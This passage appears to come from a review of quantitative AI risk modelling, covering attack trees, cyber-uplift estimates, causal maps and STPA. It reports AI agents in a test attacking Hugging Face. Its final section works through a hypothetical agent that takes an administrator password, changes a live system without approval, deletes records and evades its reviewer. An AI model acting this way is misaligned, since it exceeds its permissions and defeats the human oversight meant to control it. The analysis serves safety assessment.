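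Other common causes raise or lower the probabilities of both failures together. A race between developers might raise both to 0.8, while the absence of a race might lower both to 0.2. If a race is as likely as not, the correct probability of both failures occurring is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, but an analyst who multiplies the average probabilities would again get 0.25.

An analyst could fix this by drawing a separate tree for each case or by linking both conditions to a common cause in a Bayesian network, but would have to notice the common cause first. Barrett and Baum present the model as a first version that can help people communicate and choose interventions even without numbers, and it is more convincing for those purposes than as a basis for calculation.

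### Chains of tactics instead of a tree

The risk from AI-assisted cybercrime is easier to quantify than the risk from superintelligence, because there are past attacks to learn from. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI adds to the economic damage from cybercrime. Many of them worked at SaferAI, which develops methods for managing AI risk.

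Murray and colleagues considered drawing an attack tree for a typical network and using it to represent all similar networks, but rejected this for three reasons. AI may help attackers much more on some networks than on others, and a tree for one network can't capture that variety. Data on any specific network are sparse. Experts might also be unable to supply all the estimates, and describing how so many quantities depend on each other could lead to overfitting, where a model reproduces the quirks of its few data points. They concluded that attack trees were at the wrong level of abstraction for their purpose.

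The number of estimates required illustrates the third reason. Even in their simpler model, each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, for a total of 50 estimates per scenario. The 240 attack steps that *ThreatForest* produced for an average application would require 1,200 estimates at the same five levels.

The first two reasons apply when one network represents thousands, so they don't apply to a company that wants to protect its own network, or to the developer with the booking platform, who has only one system and knows how it works.

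Murray and colleagues replaced the tree with a chain of steps from MITRE ATT&CK. That catalogue lists 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another, and under each tactic the techniques that can achieve it. Each scenario includes only the tactics without which the attack would fail. Where it helps the estimate, a tactic is divided into techniques, which combine in one of three ways:

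- AND: the attacker needs all the techniques.
- OR: any one is enough, and the attacker can try them all.
- CHOICE: any one is enough, but the attacker can try only one.

An ordinary attack tree doesn't distinguish OR from CHOICE, although the difference affects the attacker's probability of success. The thief who could try both picking the safe's lock and cutting the safe open had a 94 per cent chance of success, but a thief who can try only one method has at most an 80 per cent chance.

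The chain is still a small tree with one large AND node at the top, but its steps are larger. An intruder might move between computers many times in one attack, but the expert gives a single probability for all those moves. The expert has fewer questions to answer, but each one is harder, and Murray and colleagues accept that the answers may be worse as a result. They also treat every tactic as either a success or a failure, although an intruder may get in and leave traces that make the later steps more difficult.

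### Nine scenarios and the source of their numbers

For each scenario, the model calculates:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The scenarios combine a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. Attackers range from level 1, hobbyists, to level 5, the most capable states on their most important operations. The last column shows how the estimate changes when attackers have the best AI of October 2025 instead of none:

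| Attacker's level | Attack | Expected damage with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing (deceptive messages) | Higher, with the largest increase |
| 2 | Data theft with purchased passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing login details to sell | Higher |
| 3 | Overloading a service until it fails | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
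| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

Uplift, the increase due to AI, therefore appears in seven of the nine scenarios. No single one of the formula's four factors accounts for most of it in every scenario. In some, AI mainly adds attacks, and in others it mainly makes attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

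Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the count of seven is weaker evidence than it seems. A random sample of cyberattacks might have shown uplift less often.

The estimates without AI come from past attacks, reports by security companies and similar sources, and an expert reviewed each scenario. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numbers from specialists. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached took part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The specialists then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again.

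This took so much time that the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. For the other eight, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave the estimates while playing five invented experts, so most of the table's estimates of the risks from language models come from a language model. One human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

In the one scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average. Its quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound because the formula multiplies the factors. If two quantities are each 70 per cent lower, their product is about one-eleventh as large. The experts' estimates of the total uplift were much larger than the model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Nobody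 compared either set of estimates with real damage, so this doesn't show that the experts were right.

The two decreases look more like a product of the method than a fact about AI. The language model did give a reason for them, which was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that it often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those of the original estimates. For quantities, they calculate the mean from the lowest, likeliest and highest values:

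mean = (lowest + 4 × likeliest + highest)/6

Suppose the low, most likely and high values without AI are 1, 2 and 21, which gives a weighted mean of 5. If the estimates with AI are 2, 3 and 4, the most likely value rises by half, but the mean falls to 3. Underestimating the worst case with AI can therefore make the risk appear to fall.

Murray and colleagues warn readers not to base decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. Even comparisons need care if the shape of a range can turn an increase into a decrease. The comparison between small and large companies is especially doubtful, because expected damage rises in one scenario and falls in the other.

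### What the benchmarks can tell

The model measures an AI's ability by its results on two sets of 40 test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The estimator has to judge what value each factor would have if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering (deceiving people into helping the attacker), yet phishing is the step with the largest estimated uplift. The language model's rationale for that estimate was that AI can write personalised e-mails and collect information about the victims. This is a reasonable argument, but the scores on hacking puzzles do little to support it.

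The column in the table describes the AI of October 2025, when the best results were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. Developers have since released much more capable systems. Murray and colleagues also estimated the damage if attackers had an AI that could solve every task, and the totals were significantly higher. These estimates become the relevant ones as systems approach full marks. After that, the risk model cannot distinguish a system that barely solves the hardest task from one that solves it easily, so researchers will need harder tasks and new estimates.

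The model also assumes that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, such as training the AI to refuse harmful requests. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers can currently get round most of them, but they suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gains full access. If that chance were 0.5 and attackers without access gained nothing, the estimated increase in damage would halve.

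### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has six steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and AI raises each chance to 0.7. The effect on the whole attack depends on how the steps are related:

| Relation between the steps | Attack succeeds without AI | Attack succeeds with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5⁶ = 1.6% | 0.7⁶ = 11.8% | 7.5 times |
| All succeed or all fail together | 50% | 70% | 1.4 times |

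If the steps succeed or fail together, assuming they are independent makes the attack look much rarer than it is and the AI look much more helpful than it is. The lowest-rating rule in *MATRA* corresponds to the second row.

Real attacks probably lie between the two. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, so that each step succeeds with probability 0.8, and the other half have strong ones, so that each step succeeds with probability 0.2. The average for each step is still 0.5, but the whole attack succeeds against a random company with probability (0.8⁶ + 0.2⁶)/2, or about 13 per cent, eight times the figure for independent steps.

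Murray and colleagues ask for the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one has succeeded, then multiply the answers, so they don't simply assume that the steps are independent. The product is the correct overall probability as long as an attacker can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones. In the example, the correct answers for the six steps are about 0.50, 0.68, 0.76, 0.79, 0.80 and 0.80. The later figures are higher because an attacker who has got that far is probably inside a weakly defended company.

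The formula can therefore handle related steps only if the experts adjust their answers in this way. An expert who thinks of an average company each time will answer 0.5 for all six steps, and the result will again be 1.6 per cent. The question specifies what the AI can do, which removes one reason for the steps to vary together, but the expert still has to allow for differences between companies and between attackers.

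### More attackers, better defences

The model links all four factors in its formula to the AI's ability, but not directly to each other. It therefore leaves out two reactions that could matter more than any single step. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence.

For example, suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success transfers $50,000 from the victim to the attacker. The damage is $5 million a year. If AI doubles the chance of success to 20%, the formula gives $10 million. But if each attempt costs the attacker $4,000, the average profit per attempt rises from $1,000 to $6,000. If this triples the number of attackers, the damage is $30 million. If companies then improve their defences and cut the chance of success to 12%, it is $18 million.

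Experts could allow for some of this when they estimate how many attackers there will be. But they make that estimate without knowing what chance of success or damage the rest of the model will produce. Fixed probabilities for a terrorist's choices have the same problem, because they hold only for today's defences.

Critics therefore suggest asking experts directly how much damage they expect a given AI system to cause in a year. An expert could then consider profits, defences and government action together. If experts agree on the narrow questions but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the answers, and a model designed by the organisers hides that disagreement.

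The model's developers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer and that broad ones leave each expert to imagine a different scenario. A single total also wouldn't show which step contributes most to the risk, which defenders need to know. The developers agree that the model is too static. They could add links between the factors, but each link would require another estimate, and poor estimates might do more harm than leaving the links out. Murray and colleagues left out defenders' responses because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That may be true for the first year or two, but it is a weaker reason in a forecast for AI systems that don't exist yet.

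The critics have the better argument about the total risk, but the developers have the better argument about where it comes from. The developers hope to use both kinds of question and compare the results. If experts' direct estimate were three times the model's figure, that would suggest the model was missing an important link, though it wouldn't show which one.

The chain of steps also limits the kinds of harm the model can describe. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain the general method behind the cyber study in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They intend it for cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they don't claim that it works for diffuse risks whose effects cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. These risks have no attacker who must complete a series of steps, and their effects can feed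 back into their causes.

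## What have causal maps contributed to the study of AI risk?

Causal maps don't require an attacker and can include feedback, so they seem better suited than attack trees to risks that spread through society. Researchers have used them to look for early signs of powerful AI and to study how governments might respond to its harms. None of this work gives a probability of catastrophe, and many of the arrows in the maps are based only on judgement.

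### Why recommend maps to AI companies?

Causal mapping meets all the criteria that Koessler and Schuett set when they looked for techniques that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could use to assess catastrophic risks. They started with more than 100 techniques from IEC 31010 and from practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They dropped those that neglect unlikely disasters or deal mainly with hardware failures. Among the rest, they preferred techniques that show how events interact, combine different people's views and look ahead.

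Koessler and Schuett doubt that fault trees and event trees can give deep insight into AI risks on their own, because such diagrams arrange yes-or-no events in straight chains. A catastrophe could depend on technical faults, politics and competition between companies, all of which affect each other. They still think that variations on these trees could be very useful, and they recommend bow-tie diagrams, which build on both. They give causal mapping the same rating as bow ties, one level below structured expert forecasting.

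They suggest mapping how dangerous capabilities depend on each other. For example, an AI system's awareness of its own situation might affect whether it seeks power. If so, testers could look for that awareness first. They also suggest mapping competition between companies and the effects of external audits, including whether companies should announce an audit in advance and whether auditors should publish what they find.

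The audit question shows why feedback matters. If auditors publish everything, a bad report could drive customers to rivals that have refused an audit. Fewer companies would then volunteer, and those that still did could lose customers to a larger number of unaudited rivals, so even fewer would volunteer. This reinforcing loop would be an argument for compulsory audits.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is an extensive catalogue that engineers can use as a checklist, so they are less likely to overlook a risk. It notes that some measures for managing risk can be sources of risk themselves. A causal map would show this as an arrow from the measure to the new risk, a link that a list of risks wouldn't show.

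Koessler and Schuett argue for causal mapping on the basis of what it can represent. They didn't test whether companies that draw maps assess their risks better than companies that don't.

### Warning signs from 2021

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) used a causal map to look for milestones that could give early warning of transformative AI, by which they mean advances that could change society in significant, hard-to-reverse ways. Surveys, by contrast, usually ask experts when AI will reach some level of ability. The answers show how much the experts disagree, but not why, or what would change their minds.

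They started from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts from fields such as computer science and neuroscience. Cremer had asked what kept machine learning from matching an average adult at the mental tasks that economically relevant work requires. They turned each limitation into a milestone. For instance, an inability to reason about causes would become the milestone of causal reasoning. Then they drew arrows between the milestones. At a minimum, an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. A milestone is a warning sign if it has many outgoing arrows or if it is a bottleneck, meaning that something important can't be reached without it.

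They tentatively named three signs:

- representations that separate an input into parts a system can recombine, which would support grammar, mathematical reasoning, the formation of concepts and flexible memory
- flexible memory, which would allow a system to keep learning and to revise old interpretations when new information arrives
- the ability to posit things that aren't visible in a scene, such as another person's intention, which would support reasoning about causes

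The experts supplied the limitations, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew all the arrows. Since the arrows determine which milestones are warning signs, the choice of signs depends much more on their judgement than on the 25 interviews. Cremer and Whittlestone call the map "far from definitive" and present it as an illustration of a method in which a group of experts would draw the arrows together. They also expect later research to split milestones and add connections, which could change the list of signs.

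The three signs are hard to check against what has happened since, because none of them comes with a test. For example, a system that saves notes to a file and rereads them can store and reuse information, but this counts as flexible memory only if flexible memory doesn't also require the system to change internally.

The first sign is also hard to confirm. Language models have become much better at mathematics since 2021, but researchers can still dispute whether the models' internal representations are separable in the way Cremer and Whittlestone describe. If they are, the sign appeared without giving a clear warning. If they aren't, mathematical reasoning improved without the milestone that was meant to support it. Even that wouldn't refute the arrow, which claims only that the milestone "allows further progress", not that progress requires it.

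Cremer and Whittlestone's other example is easier to compare with real events. They imagined a study of election manipulation and supposed, for illustration, that the main obstacle was the poor language of automated accounts, because people stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot. Progress in language processing would then be a warning sign. Bales (2025) wrote in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that text from language models had become roughly as persuasive as text written by people. Newer models are probably more persuasive. But Bales also thought it plausible that disinformation campaigns had so far had little effect on election results.

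So the supposed obstacle has shrunk, but no large effects on elections had followed by early 2025. Something else may hold manipulators back, such as the difficulty of changing anyone's vote, or the effect may take longer. The map doesn't give the time between a sign and its consequences, so readers can't use it to tell which explanation is right. Cremer and Whittlestone recognise this gap and suggest adding timescales, since a warning is useful only if it leaves time to act. They also worry that a good map of milestones could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on.

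### From harm to regulation

In 2023, Losi drew a map of feedback in AI regulation. Koessler and Schuett report that one of its arrows leads from ineffective regulation to lower support for new regulation. If low support in turn produces weak laws, the loop is reinforcing, and a poor first law makes a good second one less likely. People might instead respond to a failed law by demanding a stricter one.

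In 2026 WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues built a much larger map and turned it into a simulation, which they describe in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They first wrote short plain-English accounts of how one thing might lead to another. Part of the team then searched the literature for evidence for and against each account, while the rest connected the accounts in diagrams. They measure everything on a scale from 0 to 1, where an AI capability of 1 means full AGI. Users can change the settings to match their own beliefs.

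One of the map's main loops has four arrows:

capabilities → harms (+) → public grievance (+) → regulation (+) → capabilities (−)

The loop is balancing because it has one negative arrow. More capable AI does more harm, people become angry, governments regulate, and development slows. The evidence for the four arrows varies a good deal.

**Capabilities to harms.** AI systems already do harm. Koessler and Schuett cite facial recognition systems that discriminate against women and people of colour, and Bales cites language models that help with phishing. For the arrow to hold, though, more capable systems must do more harm than less capable ones. That is likely for crimes that depend on skill but less likely for harms that come from a system's mistakes. Defenders can also use better AI, for instance to detect phishing. Murray and colleagues' estimates support the arrow for cybercrime in seven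 of nine scenarios, although most of those estimates came from a language model.

**Harms to public grievance.** WillPetillo and colleagues point out that public anger often follows major incidents that make headlines, which come at unpredictable times. Their simulation replaces these incidents with a smooth "incident rate", so it treats one disaster and many small losses alike if they add up to the same amount. According to Bales, people may no longer agree on what is harming them if AI spreads disinformation, which may weaken this arrow over time.

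In their map from public grievance to regulation, WillPetillo and colleagues expect pressure to be lost and delays to occur at every step from an incident to a law. Companies lobby against rules, and their voluntary commitments make binding rules seem less necessary. Suppose there are five steps and each passes on 70 per cent of the pressure. Only about 17 per cent (0.7⁵) reaches the end. If the public overreacts at one step and triples the pressure there, about 72 per cent (0.7⁴ × 3) reaches the end. This is why WillPetillo and colleagues attach so much importance to anything that amplifies the response, such as politicians who act before voters demand it.

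**Regulation to capabilities.** A law slows development only if companies can't easily avoid it. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies will adapt by moving work to other jurisdictions, splitting products up or redesigning them to fall into a less regulated category. WillPetillo and colleagues add that limits on computing power could become less effective if developers learn to train a system across many sites. Paz reasons from general properties of complex systems, and the argument would be stronger with figures on how often AI companies have adapted in these ways.

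Each arrow is plausible, but the loop restrains development only if all four work.

WillPetillo and colleagues also made a small model of when a limit can stop a process that feeds on itself. What matters, they found, is how fast the gap between the process and the limit strengthens the limit, compared with how fast the process accelerates. A simple pair of equations behaves in the way they describe:

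yearly growth in capability = a × (capability − limit)

yearly growth in the limit = b × (capability − limit)

Let capability start at 100 and the limit at 0, and let a be 0.10. Capability then develops as follows:

| Year | b = 0.05 | b = 0.10 | b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 226 | 200 | 165 |
| 20 | 431 | 300 | 188 |
| 40 | 1,308 | 500 | 199 |

If b is smaller than a, the gap widens and capability grows exponentially. If they are equal, capability grows by 10 every year. If b is larger, capability levels off, here at 200. WillPetillo and colleagues conclude that the other variables affect only the timing and the level at which growth stops. But that level is crucial for safety. If people lost control of AI at a capability of 150, even the limit in the last column would come too late, because capability passes 150 in the seventh year. The result also follows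 entirely from the equations, so it doesn't show how quickly any government reacts.

### Harms that make each other worse

Analysts who study one route to catastrophe at a time can miss the combined effect of several moderate harms. Bales calls such a combination a polycrisis and breaks the argument that AI will cause one into three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will interact so that the total is much greater than the sum of the harms in isolation, and that the total will be catastrophic. Bales aims to show only that each claim is plausible enough to investigate.

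The second claim depends mainly on society's capacity to respond. Suppose a country can deal with 100 serious incidents a month, and that cyberattacks, failures of automated systems and unrest over lost jobs each cause 40. The country can handle any two of these problems, which together cause 80 incidents, but all three cause 120, so 20 incidents a month go unanswered. Analysts who studied each problem separately would have predicted no unanswered incidents.

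AI could reduce this capacity as well as exhaust it. Bales cites historical work linking inequality to unrest and weaker governments, and suggests that AI could increase inequality. Wealthy people might then protect themselves from the harms and have less reason to act on them, while disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what to do. Bales also sketches a feedback loop in which disinformation impairs society, this impairment raises unemployment, and unemployment alienates people, who then become more susceptible to disinformation.

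Some of these links have better evidence than others. The United Kingdom's health services had little spare capacity at the worst points of the Covid pandemic, which shows that one crisis can use up capacity that another would need. The disinformation loop is only a suggestion, and Bales cites nothing for its individual arrows. The arrow from disinformation to unemployment seems particularly weak, because unemployment depends on many other things.

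Bales acknowledges that the step from severe harm to existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is even more speculative. Power might become permanently concentrated in a few hands, or competition might push people to hand over most decisions to AI systems. A weakened society would also be less able to resist an AI that tried to take control. This last point matters to anyone who analyses takeover with a tree, because the chance that humans fail to stop the AI may depend on harms missing from the tree.

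Bales deliberately leaves out most effects that would reduce the harm. For instance, dramatic accidents might encourage careful regulation, which could prevent other harms, and AI might make governments more capable. Leaving these out is a reasonable way to explore how badly things could go, but it can't show how likely that is. If an analyst includes only effects that increase harm, every loop on the map will be reinforcing.

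Bales and WillPetillo and colleagues also emphasise opposite effects of harm. In Bales's account, harm mainly reduces a society's ability to respond, whereas in WillPetillo and colleagues' loop, traced above, it leads to a stronger response. Both could be right, because one shocking accident may lead to a new law while frequent accidents wear people out. A researcher could investigate this by measuring how long governments take to respond to successive incidents of similar severity. Longer delays as incidents become more common would support Bales.

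### Can evidence prove a map wrong?

An analyst could put both effects on one map, but without weights on the arrows, the map would fit any outcome. Whether a government responded quickly to an accident or did nothing, its behavior would confirm one of the arrows.

A causal map rules out effects by omitting arrows. A map with 20 factors has 20 × 19 = 380 possible arrows, and including all of them would amount to the claim that everything may affect everything. It is easy to keep adding arrows, and mapmakers usually have to defend the ones they draw but seldom the ones they omit.

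The same problem affects some of the conclusions people draw from maps. Paz argues that regulation tends to move harm to less visible places instead of removing it. If harm falls in the regulated area and nobody finds more of it elsewhere, a supporter can reply that it is well hidden. To make the claim testable, Paz would have to specify in advance where the harm should reappear and how to measure it there. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low threshold for calling something a warning sign, because they would rather monitor too many milestones than miss one. That is sensible if monitoring takes little effort, but a longer list is more likely to include something that precedes any given breakthrough by chance.

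WillPetillo and colleagues acknowledge that stacking so many uncertain claims makes the result "somewhat arbitrary". When the simulation produced an outcome they found implausible, they reconsidered the logic behind it. They use the simulation to check that their beliefs are consistent, but its output can't serve as independent evidence for those beliefs because they adjusted the model until it agreed with them. They have not yet varied the settings systematically to see which results depend on precise values.

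The main defence of causal maps is that they are useful even if their output isn't. WillPetillo and colleagues report that they became aware of more unknowns as they worked, because vague assumptions looked doubtful once they had to be exact enough to calculate with. This contradicts critics who say that putting numbers on poorly understood ideas creates false certainty. A reader who disagrees with the output also has to find the arrow or setting responsible. The defence is convincing about what mapmakers learn, but someone who sees only the finished graph may still take it for a forecast.

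Cremer and Whittlestone argue that people who fund research or write regulations already act on beliefs about what causes what, and that without a map these beliefs stay in their heads. They expect a structured group process to be wrong less often than such private judgements, though they accept that only tracking its predictions can confirm this.

Members of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (2022) mapped the main hypotheses in the debate about catastrophic AI risk and how these depend on each other. Two people who reach different conclusions can use such a map to look for the hypothesis they disagree about. They may find that they agree about most of the map and differ over one claim that someone could study.

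Forecasting questions can make a single arrow easier to test. For the arrow from public grievance to regulation, forecasters could estimate the chance that a country passes a binding law on AI development within a year, first if concern about AI in a named survey rises by 10 percentage points and then if it doesn't. Answers of 30 and 10 per cent would suggest a strong link, while answers of 12 and 10 per cent would suggest a weak one. Only one condition will come true, so only one of the forecasts can be scored. A large difference also doesn't prove that grievance causes the law, because a serious accident could cause both. The forecasters would need to ask about accidents too, which would add another factor to the map.

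## Which features of advanced AI do both diagrams miss, and do other methods capture them?

An attack tree can't represent feedback, and a causal map doesn't show which steps an attacker must combine, so each can fill a gap in the other. Neither diagram helps much if the people drawing it can't list what an AI system might do, divide the system into parts, keep up with its changes or check the diagram against real events. Engineers and AI researchers have proposed other methods that deal with some of these difficulties better.

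### Uses and failures that nobody listed

Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify most failures in advance, as Jackson and colleagues point out. An engineer can list the ways a pump can fail, such as not starting, stopping too early or leaking. This is harder for a general-purpose AI system, which can write software, answer questions about chemistry and negotiate by e-mail, because its users keep finding new things to do with it. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test acted outside the expected setting and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

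If a diagram leaves out some routes to harm, the total risk calculated from it is a lower bound, even if every estimate in the diagram is right. Suppose a regulator allows at most $100 million of expected damage a year. If the analysts' five scenarios add up to $120 million, the system is over the limit, but it may also be over if they add up to $40 million, because the scenarios nobody modelled could add more than $60 million. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider such estimates useful for comparing safeguards but less suitable for showing that a system is safe.

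Analysts may not need to list every use, though. Whatever leads an agent to leak customers' records, it has to send them somewhere, and there may be only three channels. Van hamme and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they advise developers to limit what a manipulated agent can do. It is a good answer for a company that controls its agent's permissions, but less convincing if the agent can find a software flaw and open a channel that isn't on the list, or if the question is about a whole society, where nobody controls all the permissions.

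### A model without a parts list

Engineers assess a power grid by drawing its generators, lines and transformers, finding out how often each fails and combining the figures. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain that AI models don't divide up this way. A large model consists of billions of numbers fitted to data during training. No separate part refuses dangerous requests, so there is no part whose failure rate an engineer could measure.

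Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers have no complete blueprint from which to predict a model's behaviour. Research into the inner workings of models has so far produced limited results. Further training can also change how a model behaves. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the analyst's task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

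Tests only partly make up for this. Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests in a test. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who rewords a request 100 times has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. An attacker who knows a wording that always works needs only one attempt. The 1 per cent failure rate depends more on the test than on the model, so it could be badly wrong as the value of a leaf in an attack tree.

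Analysts can still build a tree without understanding the inside of every leaf. Fault trees for reactors include human errors, although nobody can break an operator down into components. Similarly, an analyst can treat the AI model as a single leaf and divide up what surrounds it, such as its tools, its passwords and the people who approve its actions. Some of these parts allow firm guarantees. If the agent's database account has read-only access, the agent can't delete records through that account, no matter what happens inside the model.

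This is largely right, but an AI model is harder to assess than an operator. Engineers have years of experience with many different operators, whereas thousands of copies of one model may share a flaw that nobody has found. A model may also behave differently when it can tell someone is testing it, which was one of the concerns at Jackson and colleagues' workshop.

### Diagrams that go out of date

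An attack can last for weeks while the attacker and defender both adjust, and their methods change from month to month. Most risk models show one likely attack against one assumed defence. A causal map can include some of the feedback between the two sides, but it also doesn't update as their methods change.

Suppose AI halves the cost of an attack step every four months. If a company revises its attack tree once a year, the cost in the tree will be eight times the actual cost just before each revision. If it revises the tree every three months, the listed cost will be at most 1.7 times the actual cost.

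Analysts could instead build the changes into the model, for example with separate nodes for each date or rules for how defenders respond. They could also use agent-based modelling, which simulates many attackers and defenders who react to each other. Either approach needs many more estimates, some of which would be guesses about AI systems that don't exist yet.

Revising a simple diagram often is probably the better answer. Participants in the workshop suggested recording the evidence behind each assumption and revising the model when something relevant happens, such as the release of a more capable AI system or a new type of attack. For example, a leaf for exploiting a software flaw might have the note "takes a skilled person a week". If an AI system exploits the flaw in an hour during a test, the analyst knows which value to change. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a company should make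 a named person responsible for starting the next assessment.

Even so, somebody has to notice the change and have time to act on it. The workshop's participants worried that neither risk modelling nor AI testing has enough resources to keep up. Changing a leaf's value also doesn't account for any route that the new system has made possible but nobody has added to the tree.

### No record of catastrophes

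Analysts can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that worry researchers haven't happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Waiting for more evidence would defeat the models' purpose, which is to help prevent such catastrophes.

We couldn't learn much about the risk from several years without a catastrophe either. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without one is about 90 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance of ten years without one is about 99 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore barely help us distinguish between the two estimates, even though one is ten times the other.

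Data on past cybercrime exists, but Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on the damage and that databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped an attacker. Every estimate of uplift also compares what attackers can do with AI to what they could have done without it, and the latter will become harder to find out as more attackers use AI.

Researchers can test parts of a risk model even without a record of past catastrophes. The Reactor Safety Study broke a catastrophe down into smaller events, and AI researchers can do the same and test some of these events. In an uplift study, they give people a task with or without an AI system and compare the results. If analysts assume that AI raises novices' chance of completing a step from 20 to 40 per cent, but a study finds a rise from 20 to 25 per cent, they have good reason to correct their estimate for that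 step.

Researchers can also vary the inputs and see whether the same factors still matter most. Jackson and colleagues recommend such checks but acknowledge that a stable model may still be wrong. Uplift studies are more informative, but researchers can only run them for steps that they can stage safely. They can't, for example, run a trial of how a government would respond to a catastrophe.

### One agent, four methods

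Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that maintains other companies' software. The agent may change a test copy but needs human approval to change the live system. During a trial, it finds an administrator's password in a log file, uses it to repair the live system without approval, and deletes customers' records by mistake. A rival has just announced a similar product, so the developer's managers have cut testing from six weeks to two and left one reviewer to watch the agent.

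In an attack tree, the agent takes the place of the attacker, although it may only be trying to finish its task:

- **Change the live system without approval (AND)**
  - Get access (OR)
    - Use a password from a log file
    - Exploit a software flaw
  - Avoid being stopped (OR)
    - Finish before the reviewer reads the log
    - Use a command that the monitoring software ignores

The tree has four minimal attacks. Two remain after the developer removes the password from the log, so the developer also has to fix the software flaw or close both of the AI's ways to avoid being stopped. The tree doesn't include the managers, so it doesn't show that their pressure to release is a common cause that makes several leaves more likely at once. That pressure shortens testing, which makes it more likely that a flaw remains, and it means only one person reviews the logs, which takes longer.

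A causal map could start with that cause:

release pressure → testing (−) → incidents (−) → repair work (+) → release pressure (+)

This loop is reinforcing: less testing leads to more incidents, engineers lose time on repairs, and the next release falls behind schedule. The managers could break the loop by setting a minimum testing time that they can't shorten later. But the map doesn't show that the agent needs both access and a way to avoid being stopped, and it doesn't give anyone a reason to look for passwords in log files. It doesn't include likelihoods either.

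System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with how a system is controlled, not how it fails. It builds on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so checking each part separately isn't enough. The analyst names the losses to prevent, then draws who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each control action, such as an approval or a command to stop, the analyst asks when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be dangerous, and then works out why each of those cases might happen.

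Touzet and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a language model with an automatic filter and a human team to monitor it. The filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous biological procedure, and the human override comes too late. For the maintenance agent, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Controller | Control action | When it is unsafe | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
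| Managers | Approve the release | Nobody has tested the agent near a live system | The test report lists passed tests but not skipped ones |
| Reviewer | Stop the agent | The command comes too late | The log arrives only after the agent has finished |
| Agent | Change the live system | No person has approved the change | The software accepts any valid password |

All of this can happen without a broken component, since the log arrives when its designers intended and the reviewer follows the procedure. The analysis covers the managers' decision and the agent's action together, and it leads to specific remedies, such as sending the log to the reviewer while the agent is still working.

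STPA doesn't estimate likelihoods, so the developer can't tell from the table which problem to fix first. It also depends on a correct picture of who controls what. Before the trial, that picture might not have included the agent's route to the live system through the administrator's password.

A Bayesian network can link the managers' pressure to the agent's behaviour with numbers. Suppose that under high pressure, the agent changes the live system without approval with probability 0.4 and the reviewer misses it with probability 0.5. Under low pressure, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. The chance of an unapproved change that the reviewer misses is then:

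high pressure: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

low pressure: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

High pressure makes the outcome ten times as likely. If the developer had set a limit of 0.05, it would have to postpone the release or reduce the pressure. The network shows how much the pressure matters, but all four inputs are judgements because the agent is new. The network also leaves out the feedback from incidents to pressure unless the analyst repeats the nodes for each month, and it doesn't help anyone discover the password in the log.

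### Searching for hazards by aspect

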